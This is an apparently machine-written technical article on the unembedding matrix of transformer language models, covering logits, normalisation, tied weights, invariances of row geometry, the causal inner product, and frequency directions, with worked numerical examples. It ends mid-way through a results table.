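# What the unembedding matrix of a language model reveals about its concepts

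## What is the unembedding matrix, and how does it score tokens?

The unembedding matrix is the last weight matrix of an autoregressive transformer, the type of neural network behind most current language models. An autoregressive model produces text one token at a time, using the text so far to compute a probability for each possible next token. Tokens are words, parts of words, punctuation marks or single characters from a fixed list called the vocabulary. The unembedding matrix, written W_U, holds one vector per vocabulary token, and the model scores each token by comparing that vector with the model's final internal state. The matrix is also called the LM head, the output embedding or the readout.

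Researchers take an interest in W_U partly because each row is the vector for a known token, such as "queen", whereas most other weights in a network aren't labelled with what they represent. The matrix is also easy to study. Miyashita (2026), in *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!*, extracted groups of related tokens from three open models with five lines of code and without running the models on any text. It is much less clear whether such groups show how a model organises concepts while it computes, or only how the words it can output relate to one another as outputs.

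### From tokens to probabilities

A forward pass, one run of the network from input to output, starts by fetching a vector of d numbers for each token of the text from the input embedding matrix, which holds one for every token in the vocabulary. This vector is the starting state of the residual stream, the running vector at each token position to which every layer adds its output. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes how, in each layer, an attention block adds information from other positions in the text, and a feed-forward block then adds a transformation of the position's own vector. Because layers only add, the vector after the last layer is the sum of the token's embedding and the outputs of all the attention and feed-forward blocks.

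A normalisation step then rescales this sum. *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2025) calls the result the final hidden state, h. *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction* (Xu, 2026) uses the same name for the vector before normalisation, so the meaning of "the final hidden state" depends on the paper.

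The model then applies the unembedding matrix W_U, which has one row of d numbers, w_v, for each token v. The token's score, or logit, is the dot product of w_v and h, computed by multiplying their matching entries and adding up the results.

logit_v = h · w_v

Unembedding matrices are large. The one in GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, has 201,088 rows of 2,880 numbers, or about 579 million weights. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) includes the unembedding in the 5.13 billion parameters active for each token, so it makes up about 11% of them. The matrix in Google's Gemma-2-2B has 256,000 rows of 2,304 numbers in Miyashita's table, and the one in Alibaba's Qwen2.5-1.5B has 151,936 rows of 1,536. Published figures often differ slightly because row counts and vocabulary sizes do not always match exactly.

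Softmax turns the logits into probabilities. It raises e to the power of each logit and divides each result by the total, so the probabilities are positive and sum to one.

We can show the whole computation using a model with three tokens and d = 2. Let the row for "king" be (1, 1), the row for "queen" (1, −1) and the row for "apple" (−1, 0), and let h be (2, 0.5).

| Token | Row | Logit | Probability |
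|---|---|---|---|
| king | (1, 1) | 2 + 0.5 = 2.5 | 0.73 |
| queen | (1, −1) | 2 − 0.5 = 1.5 | 0.27 |
| apple | (−1, 0) | −2 + 0 = −2 | 0.01 |

### Rows as directions

Each row has as many entries as h, so it gives a direction in which h can move. Moving h along a token's row raises that token's logit more than any other move of the same length, which is why people read rows as candidate concept directions. In the example, adding (1, 1), the row for "king", to h raises the logit of "king" by 2, leaves that of "queen" unchanged and lowers that of "apple" by 1.

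The choice between two tokens depends only on the difference between their rows, the row contrast:

logit_king − logit_queen = h · (w_king − w_queen)

Here the contrast is (0, 2) and the difference in logits is 1, so "king" is e¹, or about 2.7, times as probable as "queen". That ratio doesn't depend on the row for "apple" or on the first coordinate of h. Changing h to (5, 0.5) makes "apple" far less likely but keeps the ratio at 2.7, while changing it to (2, −0.5) makes "queen" about 2.7 times as probable as "king". In Xu's example, "She poured the milk into the", both "cup" and "glass" are plausible next words. Raising both logits equally doesn't affect the choice between them, but a much smaller change in the difference between the logits can reverse it.

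Adding the same constant to every logit doesn't change the probabilities that softmax produces. Adding the same vector to every row of the unembedding matrix shifts all the logits equally, so it doesn't change the probabilities either. This is one of several ways to change the matrix without changing the model's behaviour.

Each row corresponds to a string of characters, regardless of its meaning. In *Sparse Readout Prism*, He, Shen and colleagues (2026) compared the scores of "bug" and "insect" in Qwen3.5-2B on the text "The programmer reproduced the crash and filed a", and "bug" scored 20.37 logits higher. The same row scores "bug" in a text about beetles, so whatever separates the two senses must come from h.

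### Normalisation, gains and caps

The normalisation before W_U discards the length of the residual-stream vector. Most recent models use RMSNorm, which divides a vector by the root mean square of its entries. Finlayson and colleagues note that the output then has length √d regardless of the input's length (apart from the effect of a tiny constant that prevents division by zero). This length is about 54 for GPT-OSS-120B and 48 for Gemma-2-2B. In two dimensions, (3, 3) and (40, 40) both become (1, 1).

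The model then multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain. In the example, gains of 2 and 0.5 turn (1, 1) into h = (2, 0.5). The gains stretch the sphere of normalised vectors into an ellipsoid, so the length of h can vary with its direction but does not depend on the length of the residual-stream vector. The logits also lie on an ellipsoid. Finlayson and colleagues used this to identify which of several open models had produced a given output. The output fitted its own model's ellipsoid better than any other model's by several orders of magnitude.

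Since the gains and W_U are both fixed after training, an analyst can multiply the gains into the rows once and leave them out of h. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) gives the general formula, which also covers LayerNorm, an older scheme that first subtracts the mean of the vector's entries:

u_v = P(g ⊙ w_v)

Here g is the vector of gains, ⊙ multiplies entry by entry, and P subtracts the mean (for RMSNorm, P does nothing). If the normalisation also adds a learned bias b, each token's logit gets an extra w_v · b that is the same in every context. Folding leaves every logit unchanged. In the example, the folded rows are (2, 0.5), (2, −0.5) and (−2, 0), and their dot products with (1, 1) are still 2.5, 1.5 and −2.

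The angles between the rows do change. The original rows for "king" and "queen" are at right angles, with a cosine of 0, while the folded rows have a cosine of 0.88. Anyone claiming that two tokens have similar rows therefore needs to specify which version of the matrix they mean. Xu folds the gains in and subtracts the mean row, while Miyashita analyses the matrix as stored.

Some models add a further step after the matrix. *Gemma 2* (2024), Google's report on that model family, describes a soft cap that replaces each final logit x with 30 · tanh(x/30), which keeps all logits between −30 and 30. According to He and colleagues, Gemma 4 applies the same cap. The cap preserves the ranking of tokens, so the sign of h · (w_A − w_B) still shows which of two tokens has the higher logit, but it changes the odds between them. It barely changes logits near zero and shrinks large ones much more. For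 example, raw logits of 28 and 25 become roughly 22.0 and 20.5, so the higher-scoring token goes from about 20 times as likely as the other to about 4.5 times as likely.

The distortion can be large enough to matter in experiments. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) tested a prediction that treats the output step as approximately linear. On tasks with two possible labels, the prediction was off by a median of 28% for Gemma 2, compared with 2.1–5.6% for models without a cap. Removing Gemma 2's cap eliminated most of the difference.

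### Tied and untied weights

The input embedding matrix and W_U have the same shape, so a model can use a single matrix for both, in which case its weights are called tied. Tying saves a large share of the parameters in a small model. In *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space*, Lopardo, Harish and colleagues (2026) calculate that the two matrices together make up 73.4% of the parameters of Pythia-70M, a small research model, but only 9.2% of the 2.8-billion-parameter version. Tying doesn't necessarily make a small model less accurate. In *onóna* (2026), a 142-million-parameter model finished training with a slightly higher loss, by 0.009 nats, with a separate output matrix than with tied weights.

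Large models mostly use separate embedding and unembedding matrices, but some share one matrix for both, so each model has to be checked. *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026) lists several model families that do each. GPT-OSS keeps them separate, since OpenAI gives 1.16 billion parameters for embedding and unembedding together, twice the 579 million in a single matrix.

| Open models | Weights | Source |
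|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 | tied | He and colleagues |
| Gemma 3, Llama 3.2, SmolLM2 | tied | *Kronecker Embeddings* |
| Qwen3 at 0.6B, 1.7B and 4B | tied | Lopardo and colleagues |
| Qwen3 at 8B and above | untied | Lopardo and colleagues |
| OLMo 2 and 3, Llama 3, DeepSeek-V3, Pythia | untied | Lopardo and colleagues |
| Ministral 3 8B, DeepSeek-R1 distillations (7B and 8B) | untied | He and colleagues |
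| GPT-OSS 20B and 120B | untied | OpenAI (from parameter counts) |

Tying complicates any claim about W_U alone. In an untied model, training shapes the rows only through their role in scoring outputs. In a tied model, each row also enters the residual stream as input whenever its token appears in the text, so two rows may be close because their tokens are similar as inputs, similar as outputs, or both.

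When a model uses the same matrix for input and output, the output role seems to shape it more. Lopardo and colleagues compared tied and untied versions of OLMo-1B by fitting a linear map from each untied matrix to the tied one and measuring the average cosine similarity between vectors for the same token. The similarity was 0.719 for the untied output matrix and 0.525 for the untied input matrix. Comparing GPT-Neo-2.7B with Pythia-2.8B gave 0.637 and 0.507. This is probably because about 70% of the training signal reaching the shared matrix in the first 1,000 steps, measured by gradient norm, came from the output side.

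Multiplying the input-side gradients by five raised the shared matrix's similarity to the untied input matrix only from 0.216 to 0.222, and lowered its similarity to the output matrix from 0.384 to 0.369. These changes are in the predicted direction, but they are small and come from one training run per setting. The two original OLMo runs also used different versions of the training data. It is therefore reasonable to treat a tied matrix as mainly an output matrix, but a pattern found only in tied models could still be partly due to the matrix's input role. One way to check is to look for the pattern in both tied and untied models. *Kronecker Embeddings* did this for the clustering of tokens by typography and found it in both.

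### The basic tools

Studies of the matrix commonly use the covariance of its rows, Σ, a d-by-d matrix that records how widely the rows spread along each coordinate and how the coordinates vary together. Its eigenvectors are perpendicular directions along which the spread can be measured separately, and each eigenvalue is the amount of spread (the variance) along its direction. With the mean row subtracted, the three rows of the example have a variance of 0.89 along the first axis, which separates "apple" from the two royal words, and 0.67 along the second, which separates "king" from "queen".

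Singular value decomposition (SVD) breaks W_U into perpendicular directions in hidden-state space, each with a singular value and a pattern of scores over the vocabulary. Moving h one unit along a direction changes the logits by that direction's pattern times its singular value. If we first subtract the mean row from every row of W_U, these directions are the eigenvectors of the covariance matrix Σ.

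A linear probe is a simple classifier trained on hidden states to predict some property of the text, such as whether a sentence is in the past tense. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns a large dictionary of directions and rebuilds each vector from a few of them. Researchers usually train SAEs on hidden states, but He et al. trained theirs on the rows of W_U, and in their main experiments rebuilt each row from at most 256 dictionary entries.

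### Rows, hidden states and computation

Covariance, SVD and an SAE trained on the matrix's rows describe the matrix without running any text through the model. In the example, they would show that "king" and "queen" differ along the second axis.

Testing whether hidden states encode the sex of the person under discussion requires text and a probe, because the unembedding matrix alone doesn't show this. Midway through a sentence about a queen, for example, the next token may well be "the", and the contrast between "king" and "queen" has no bearing on that prediction. The residual stream may still encode the person's sex, because attention blocks at later positions can use that information.

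A successful probe also does not establish that the model uses what the probe found. Testing that requires intervening on the state along the direction and checking whether the model's behaviour changes as expected. At the last step, the result is known in advance, because moving h along the difference between two tokens' rows of W_U must change the odds between those tokens. This is not guaranteed at earlier layers, where different weights act on the residual stream and a direction taken from W_U may have little effect on what they compute.

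## When do distances and angles between the rows mean anything?

Many studies of the unembedding matrix start by measuring how close its rows are, either by distance or by the cosine of the angle between them. In the running example, folding the gains into the rows changed the cosine between "king" and "queen" from 0 to 0.88 without changing any prediction. To interpret such a number, an analyst therefore needs a reason to prefer one version of the matrix over all the others that give the same predictions.

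### Two changes that preserve every prediction

One change is the shift described earlier, which adds the same vector b to every row. In the example, adding b = (2, 0) gives (3, 1) for "king", (3, −1) for "queen" and (1, 0) for "apple". Since h is (2, 0.5), all three logits rise by 4 and the probabilities don't change. But the cosine between "king" and "queen" goes from 0 to 0.8, and the cosine between "king" and "apple" goes from −0.71 to 0.95.

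A shift of this kind can change the cosines between rows, because cosines measure angles from the origin. Distances and row contrasts stay the same, because b cancels in the difference between two rows. Subtracting the mean row from every row removes the ambiguity, since matrices that differ only by a shift have the same centred rows. In the example, the centred rows for "king" and "queen" have a cosine of −0.38 for both the original matrix and the shifted one.

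The other change multiplies every row by an invertible matrix A and every hidden state by the inverse transpose of A, written A⁻ᵀ. The two cancel in the logit:

(A⁻ᵀh) · (A w_v) = hᵀA⁻¹A w_v = h · w_v

The matrix A = diag(2, 0.5) doubles the first coordinate and halves the second. Applying it gives the folded matrix from before, since folding in the gains is a special case of this change. Using its inverse, diag(0.5, 2), instead also leaves the logits unchanged but makes the cosine −0.88.

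| Version of the matrix | Cosine, king–queen | Distance, king–queen | Distance, king–apple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 2 | 2.24 |
| Shifted by (2, 0) | 0.80 | 2 | 2.24 |
| A = diag(2, 0.5) | 0.88 | 1 | 4.03 |
| A = diag(0.5, 2) | −0.88 | 4 | 2.24 |

All four versions give the same probabilities, yet the nearest neighbour of "king" is "queen" in three of them and "apple" in the last.

Both changes preserve some relations. If the contrast "queen" minus "king" points in the same direction as "woman" minus "man" in one version, it does in every version, because A transforms both contrasts in the same way.

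### How much do the predictions determine?

*On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations* (Roeder et al., 2020) showed that for a large family of predictive models, the predictions determine the learned representations up to a linear transformation. In these models, a non-linear change to the representations would alter the predictions.

For a language model the reasoning is short. Suppose two models with the same d give the same probabilities in every context x. Then they agree on the log-odds between any token v and some reference token 0:

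(w_v − w_0) · h(x) = (w′_v − w′_0) · h′(x)

Suppose the contrasts between d tokens and token 0 are linearly independent in the first model. If L is the square matrix with these contrasts as its rows, and L′ is the matrix of the second model's contrasts for the same tokens, the equation becomes L h(x) = L′ h′(x), so h(x) = L⁻¹L′ h′(x). The same matrix, L⁻¹L′, therefore converts the second model's hidden states into the first's in every context. If the hidden states also span all d dimensions, this matrix is invertible, and the rows of the two models can differ only by a shift and multiplication by an invertible matrix A.

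The survey *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) describes a related "all-or-none" theorem by Marconato and colleagues (2024). Under certain conditions, a linear property of this kind holds either in every model with a given output distribution or in none. Parallel row contrasts are an easy case to check. If "queen" minus "king" is parallel to "woman" minus "man", then the log-odds of "queen" over "king" are a constant multiple of the log-odds of "woman" over "man" in every context, which someone could verify from the model's output probabilities alone. Parallel contrasts are thus a robust finding, but they establish a regularity in the outputs.

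Two real models never make exactly the same predictions, and exact identification holds only in the limit of infinite data and compute. In experiments, Roeder and colleagues found that learned representations came closer to matching, up to a linear map, as model capacity and dataset size increased.

### Which freedom remains inside a trained network

The algebra above allows us to replace h with A⁻ᵀh for any invertible A. But in a transformer, the rest of the network has to produce the new h, and the architecture rules out most choices of A.

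Most choices of A would tilt the ellipsoid on which RMSNorm and its gains place h, and no setting of the gains can produce a tilted one. Rotations do get through. If one folds every set of gains into the weights that follow it, one can rotate the whole residual stream and adjust each layer's weights to undo the rotation when they read from the stream and reapply it when they write. RMSNorm doesn't interfere, because a rotation leaves a vector's length alone. (With LayerNorm, the rotation must also respect the subtraction of the mean entry.)

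Rotations preserve all angles and distances, so the cosine between two centred rows, with the gains folded in, has a definite value for a given RMSNorm network. The cosine between rows as stored does not, because doubling a column of W_U and halving the matching gain can change it without changing the model's outputs.

In an ordinary untied model, the shift still leaves the probabilities unchanged. In a tied model, it would also change every input vector the layers receive. A soft cap also makes the shift affect the probabilities. In the earlier example with raw logits of 28 and 25, subtracting 20 from both before Gemma 2's cap raises the odds from about 4.5 to about 17.

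Even when the cosine between two rows has a definite value, that value may be an accident of training. In *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, Yao, Li and Liu (2026) accept that training produces one particular set of weights with a definite geometry. But they argue that a quantity that varies between weight settings that compute the same function is a property of the weights and the training procedure. They say any more general claim requires showing that the quantity is stable across random seeds and training runs. The same standard seems reasonable for row cosines, because another network of the same design could learn nearly the same predictions with a different A.

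Their clearest example of such a quantity is the cosine between two keys in an attention head. The head scores a pair of positions by the dot product of a query vector and a key vector, so one can multiply the queries by an invertible matrix and the keys by its inverse transpose without changing any scores. This can change the cosines between keys, so those cosines aren't a property of the function the model computes. The residual stream stays the same, so this example gives no reason to distrust angles there.

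Yao and colleagues propose that any claim of a linear representation should specify the transformations under which it still holds, the kind of object that represents the concept, the procedure that extracts that object, and the property asserted of it. Their first example is a study of refusal by Arditi and colleagues, which took one vector from hidden states and used it in two interventions. One added the vector at its original length, and the other removed its direction, for which length is irrelevant. Arditi and colleagues reported both as evidence for a single refusal direction, although the two uses depend on different assumptions.

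Applying this kind of audit to the unembedding matrix gives the following results.

| Quantity computed from the rows | Survives a shift | Survives any invertible A | Survives a rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether two row contrasts are parallel | yes | yes | yes |
| Rank of the centred rows | yes | yes | yes |
| Cosines between uncentred rows | no | no | yes |
| Cosines between centred rows | yes | no | yes |
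| Distances and nearest neighbours | yes | no | yes |
| Eigenvalues of the centred covariance Σ | yes | no | yes |
| Reconstruction error of an SAE | yes, if its biases absorb the shift | no | yes |

Clusters of rows, the ranking of singular directions and SAE features all depend on quantities in the lower part of the table, so they describe a particular version of the matrix.

### A concept has one direction in the rows and another in the hidden states

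The linear representation hypothesis is that a model represents high-level concepts, such as the language of a text or the sex of a person in it, as directions. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023) formalized this hypothesis in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* and used it to choose how to measure angles.

"The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models" defines a concept as something that can change in an output word while everything else about the word stays the same. Each concept is specified by counterfactual pairs, which are words that differ only in that respect. For male⇒female, these include ("man", "woman") and ("king", "queen"). Two concepts are causally separable if every combination of their values is possible. Male⇒female and English⇒French are separable, since "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover all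 four combinations. English⇒French and English⇒Russian are not, because a word can't change to French and to Russian independently.

A concept has a row-side direction r if the row contrast of every counterfactual pair is a positive multiple of r. It follows that r acts as a probe on the final hidden state:

log-odds of "queen" over "king" = h · (w_queen − w_king) = α (h · r)

The positive number α may differ from pair to pair, but r is the same for all of them. A probe trained on hidden states could also pick up correlated facts, for example if French texts were mostly about men. The row-side direction doesn't have this problem, so Park and colleagues suggest that it might be seen as an ideal probe.

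The hidden-state direction, s, comes from pairs of contexts, such as "He is the monarch of England" and "She is the monarch of England". A pair qualifies if the second context makes the female value more likely and does not change the odds for any separable concept. If the hidden-state differences for all qualifying pairs are positive multiples of one vector, that vector is s. Park and colleagues show that s has a positive dot product with the concept's r and a dot product of zero with the r of every separable concept. Moving h along s therefore changes only the target concept's odds.

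The vectors r and s can point in quite different directions. In the running example, we can replace "apple" with two French words, "roi" and "reine", whose rows are (2, 2) and (2, 0).

| | Male | Female |
|---|---|---|
| English | king (1, 1) | queen (1, −1) |
| French | roi (2, 2) | reine (2, 0) |

Both male⇒female contrasts are (0, −2), and both English⇒French contrasts are (1, 1). Adding (0, −2) to h raises the log-odds of "queen" over "king" by 4, but it also lowers the log-odds of "roi" over "king" by 2, so it changes the language as well as the sex. Adding (1, −1) raises the log-odds of "queen" over "king" by 2 and doesn't change the log-odds of "roi" over "king". So r points along (0, −1) and s points along (1, −1), and the angle between them is 45 degrees.

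Software stores both kinds of direction as lists of d numbers, so they are easy to confuse. But the linear change turns r into Ar and s into A⁻ᵀs. Yao and colleagues prove that in two or more dimensions, the only rule that converts one kind of direction into the other consistently for every A is the useless one that sends everything to zero. A useful conversion needs an inner product, which is a rule for computing lengths and angles.

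### From separable concepts to the inverse of Σ

The ordinary inner product of two vectors u and v is their dot product, uᵀv. Other inner products have the form uᵀMv, where M is a symmetric, positive definite matrix. Park and colleagues call an inner product causal if the row-side directions r and r′ of any two causally separable concepts are orthogonal under it, meaning that rᵀMr′ = 0.

With such an M, the vector Mr meets both conditions for being the hidden-state partner of r. Its dot product with r is positive, and its dot product with the r′ of every separable concept is zero. If r and the directions of d − 1 separable concepts together span the whole space, only one direction can meet these conditions, so Mr = s, up to length.

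One could in principle solve for M from known concept directions, but with thousands of dimensions this would take thousands of concepts. Park and colleagues instead assume that separable concepts vary independently across the vocabulary. For example, learning that a randomly drawn token is French should reveal little about whether it refers to a man or a woman. Formally, they assume that s · w and s′ · w are independent across tokens when the two concepts are separable, though the proof only needs them to be uncorrelated. This assumption concerns the vocabulary with each token counted once, and the two may well be correlated in running text.

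The derivation then has three steps.

1. Take d mutually separable concepts whose row-side directions span the space, scale each direction to length 1 under M, and make them the columns of a matrix G. Orthogonality gives GᵀMG = I, so M⁻¹ = GGᵀ.
2. The hidden-state partners are the columns of MG. If their scores are uncorrelated across the vocabulary, then GᵀMΣMG is a diagonal matrix with positive entries. Call it D⁻¹.
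3. Substituting the first result into the second gives Σ = GD⁻¹Gᵀ. If D is the identity matrix, then Σ = GGᵀ = M⁻¹, and M is the inverse of Σ.

The conditions on the concepts don't determine D, and Park and colleagues say they have no principle for choosing it. They set it to the identity for simplicity. For the d concepts in G, other values of D change only the relative lengths of their directions. But the choice affects the angles between other concepts, so a moderate similarity between two related, non-separable concepts partly reflects this choice.

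In the four-word example the result is exact. Scoring "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" with the sex partner (1, −1) gives 0, 2, 0 and 2. Scoring them with the language partner (1, 0) gives 1, 1, 2 and 2. The two lists are uncorrelated, as the assumption requires. The centred covariance of the four rows and its inverse are

Σ = [0.25, 0.25; 0.25, 1.25] and Σ⁻¹ = [5, −1; −1, 1]

where a semicolon separates the rows of a matrix. Multiplying the contrast (0, −2) by Σ⁻¹ gives (2, −2), which points along (1, −1), as it should. The result also depends heavily on the balance of the vocabulary. Putting "apple" back with its row of (−1, 0) makes the two lists of scores correlated, and the cosine between the sex and language contrasts under Σ⁻¹ goes from 0 to −0.61. The ordinary cosine between them is −0.71, so one unbalanced word in five undoes most of the improvement.

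Whether or not these assumptions hold, angles between contrasts under Σ⁻¹ are the same in every version of the matrix that makes the same predictions. If A multiplies the rows, Σ becomes AΣAᵀ, and the two changes cancel in rᵀΣ⁻¹r′. Centring removes the shift. This solves the problem of arbitrary coordinates, but it doesn't show that the angles have anything to do with meaning.

Whitening the centred rows, which means multiplying them by Σ^(−1/2), makes their ordinary dot product equal to the causal inner product. Multiplying the hidden states by the inverse factor, Σ^(1/2), then makes r and s point in the same direction. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) uses a shared space for rows and hidden states on this basis.

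### The test on LLaMA-2

Park and colleagues tested their account on LLaMA-2-7B, an open model from Meta with a 32,000-token vocabulary and 4,096 dimensions. Most of the 27 concepts they used are grammatical, such as singular⇒plural. The others include male⇒female, country⇒capital, four pairs of languages, and a contrast between common and rare synonyms. They could use only words that are single tokens, which excluded words such as "princess" and left between 4 and 63 word pairs per concept.

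For each pair, they estimated the concept's row-side direction from the other pairs and projected the held-out contrast onto it, using the Σ⁻¹ inner product. As a baseline, they projected the contrasts of 100,000 random word pairs onto the same direction. The concept's own contrasts aligned with it much better than the random ones did for every concept except thing⇒part, which includes pairs such as "bus" and "seats". Because parallel vectors stay parallel under any A, this is probably the most solid of their results about the rows.

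They then computed the inner product for all 351 pairs of concept directions and published the values as a heatmap without a summary statistic. Most are close to zero. Larger values appear in blocks, mainly among the ten verb concepts and among the four language pairs.

The ordinary dot product, used as the baseline, did surprisingly well on LLaMA-2, with most separable concepts again close to orthogonal. Park and colleagues suggest that initialisation or some effect of training may favour rows that spread about equally in all directions. Σ⁻¹ still gave better results on particular concepts. Under the dot product, the common⇒rare direction overlapped with many concepts that should be separable from it, and these overlaps were much smaller under Σ⁻¹. English⇒French had little similarity to French⇒German and French⇒Spanish under the dot product but high similarity to both under Σ⁻¹.

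On Google's Gemma-2B, the dot product failed to capture the concept structure, while the inner product based on Σ⁻¹ still captured it. Park and colleagues suggest this is because Gemma ties its weights, which gives the origin a meaning. That can't be the full explanation, because they built the concept directions from differences between rows, which don't depend on the origin. Tying may also make the spread of the rows more uneven, which would affect the dot product but not the inner product based on Σ⁻¹.

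Park and colleagues also tested how row directions relate to hidden states, using 218 French and 214 Spanish contexts from Wikipedia. Each context stopped just before a French or Spanish word from a translation list, so the model was about to output a word in that language. The row-side direction for French⇒Spanish separated the two groups, but the one for male⇒female did not. This confirms that the rows can be used to detect what the model is about to output, though the definition of a logit nearly guarantees this. Adding the matching hidden-state direction, computed with Σ⁻¹, also shifted the next word as predicted. They studied only the final hidden state, not intermediate layers.

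The near-zero values may not prove much. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.016 in absolute value, so unrelated concepts should look orthogonal under almost any inner product. In *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) examined this paper and a follow-up on categories and hierarchies, and concluded that the reported orthogonality appears practically everywhere, including in places where it shouldn't. As Yao and colleagues summarise it, the argument is that high dimensions produce near-orthogonality in general and that whitening can induce it.

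In the three-token example, whitening the original rows for "king", "queen" and "apple" turns them into an equilateral triangle, with "king" exactly as far from "apple" as from "queen". Whitening makes any d + 1 rows that span d dimensions equally distant from each other, whatever the tokens mean, and any two contrasts with no word in common are then exactly orthogonal. LLaMA-2 has about eight tokens per dimension, so whitening can't fully determine its distances and angles, but it still tends to make the distances more equal and the contrasts closer to orthogonal.

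The blocks of related concepts are better evidence, because generic orthogonality would not produce them. But some of this structure might arise simply because the concepts share words. In the equilateral arrangement, where all words are equally far apart, two contrasts that share a word have a cosine of 0.5 or −0.5. Several of the verb concepts start from the same base forms. English⇒French shares a language with French⇒German but not with German⇒Spanish, and it was nearly orthogonal to the latter. Computing the directions from word lists with no overlap would be a useful control.

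### A test of the geometry in cross-lingual transport

If Σ⁻¹ captures the geometry of meaning, whitening might help to carry a concept direction from one language to another. Acharya, Rimal and Dhakal (2026), in *Concepts Whisper*, tested this in 17 open base models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, using four language pairs in each, for 68 combinations. The baseline was Procrustes alignment, which finds the rotation Q that best matches one set of vectors to another. The whitened version first whitens the source vectors, then rotates them, and finally reverses the whitening on the target side:

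v_target = Σ_target^(1/2) Qᵀ Σ_source^(−1/2) v_source

Any advantage over plain alignment could come from the eigenvectors of Σ, as the causal account predicts, or just from shrinking some directions more than others. To tell these apart, Acharya and colleagues built fake covariances with the same eigenvalues as the real ones but random perpendicular eigenvectors, using five random seeds.

| | Beat plain alignment | Mean gain over plain alignment |
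|---|---|---|
| Real eigenvectors | 50.3% | 0.0009 |
| Random eigenvectors | 51.0% | 0.0010 |

The difference between real and random eigenvectors was far from significant (p = 0.95). Without the language pair that includes English, the real eigenvectors still did no better, with a win rate of 49.2% compared with 50.9% for the random ones. Acharya and colleagues attribute any benefit of whitening to its general effect on the spectrum, but there was hardly any benefit, since both versions beat plain alignment only about half the time.

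This is evidence against the idea that the eigenvectors of Σ form a semantic coordinate system useful for translating between languages. The derivation of Σ⁻¹ is unaffected because it implies nothing about translation. The experiment also didn't measure whether separable concepts are orthogonal.

It may also have been a weak test of the causal geometry. Both languages in each comparison belong to the same model and so share the same arbitrary A, which leaves whitening little to correct. The transport formula also uses Σ^(−1/2), the factor for whitening row-side directions, although Acharya and colleagues normally extract concept directions from activations, for which Park and colleagues prescribe Σ^(1/2).

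Acharya and colleagues also computed the covariance differently from Park and colleagues. They didn't subtract the mean row, so their Σ changes under a shift, and they added 0.1 to every eigenvalue to stabilise the inverse. If most eigenvalues are much smaller than 0.1, whitening does little more than multiply everything by a constant, which would be enough to make real and random eigenvectors perform alike. The average eigenvalue for rows of length 1 in 4,096 dimensions is about 0.0002. A stronger test would transfer row-side directions between separately trained models, where A can differ, and use a much smaller stabilising term.

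## What do the largest and smallest directions of the matrix do?

The rows of W_U spread further in some directions than in others. In Gemma-2-2B, Miyashita found a largest singular value of 410, a second of 107 and a twentieth of 33, followed by more than 2,000 smaller ones. Moving h one unit along the first direction therefore changes the logits almost four times as much, overall, as moving it one unit along the second. The top directions are closely related to the average row and to how common each token is. The bottom directions barely affect the logits directly, yet some neurons write to them heavily.

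### The mean row and the narrow cone

Suppose every row is the sum of a large shared vector m and a smaller vector of its own. The rows then all lie in a narrow cone around m. If the smaller vectors are unrelated and have a typical length s, the cosine between two rows is about |m|² / (|m|² + s²), which is 0.9 when |m| is three times s.

Researchers call this crowding anisotropy, and at first they mostly treated it as a defect. Gao and colleagues (2019) named it the representation degeneration problem. *Understanding Token Probability Encoding in Output Embeddings* (Cho, Sakai and colleagues, 2024) summarises this early work as finding that the shared component makes word vectors less expressive and may be caused by word frequency.

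Later work describes a milder effect. *Fishing for Magikarp* (Land and Bartolo, 2024) reports very similar rows in Google's first Gemma models and cites Biś and colleagues (2021), who attributed such similarity to training that pushes all the vectors in a common direction. The component that all rows share is a shift of the kind described earlier, so it does no harm at the output step in an untied model without a soft cap.

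A step of gradient descent moves row v by a multiple of (y_v − p_v)h, where p_v is the probability the model gave to token v, and y_v is 1 for the token that came next and 0 for all others. The step pulls the correct token's row towards h and pushes every other row away from it. These moves add up to zero across the vocabulary, so plain gradient descent would leave the mean row unchanged. Optimisers such as Adam scale each weight's step separately, so they can move the mean row. Either method often pulls the rows of common tokens towards h, but only pushes away the rows of tokens that never occur.

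### The frequency direction

The rows also differ from one another along a direction that tracks how probable each token is on average. Cho and colleagues derive this from softmax. In one context, the log-probability of token v is h · w_v − log Z, where Z is the softmax total. Averaging over many contexts gives

average log-probability of v = h̄ · w_v − average of log Z

where h̄ is the mean final hidden state. The last term is the same for every token, so differences in average log-probability depend only on how far each row extends along h̄. Cho and colleagues work with the logarithm of the average probability, which is a slightly different quantity, and show that the two are close when the logits are concentrated.

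To test this, they ran 8,192 samples of Wikipedia text through four models and averaged the output probabilities over all positions. They then used linear regression to predict each token's log average probability from the entries of its row. The table gives the adjusted R², which is the share of the variation the regression explains, corrected for the number of predictors.

| Model | Weights | From unembedding rows | From input embeddings |
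|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | tied | 0.892 | same matrix |
| GPT-2 XL | tied | 0.893 | same matrix |
| Pythia-2.8B | untied | 0.856 | 0.814 |
| GPT-J-6B | untied | 0.882 | 0.658 |

Replacing the probabilities with random numbers gave 0.001 or less. The good fits from the unembedding rows are not very surprising, because the equation above is exact and the only approximation is swapping the average and the logarithm. The fits from the separate input embeddings are more informative, since no such equation applies to them. Cho and colleagues also found that almost all the directions that correlate strongly with output probability are among the top principal components, so frequency is concentrated near the top of the spectrum.

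They then edited the rows of ten randomly chosen tokens in three of the models. Each edit moved a row along the estimated direction to multiply the token's average probability by a chosen factor, from 1/20 to 20. The error is the absolute difference between the logarithms of the intended and achieved factors. An error of 0.19 means the edit missed its target by a factor of about 1.2.

| | Original Wikipedia samples | New Wikipedia samples | Books |
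|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| GPT-2, random direction | 1.33 | 1.33 | 1.29 |
| GPT-2, shuffled direction | 1.18 | 1.18 | 1.18 |
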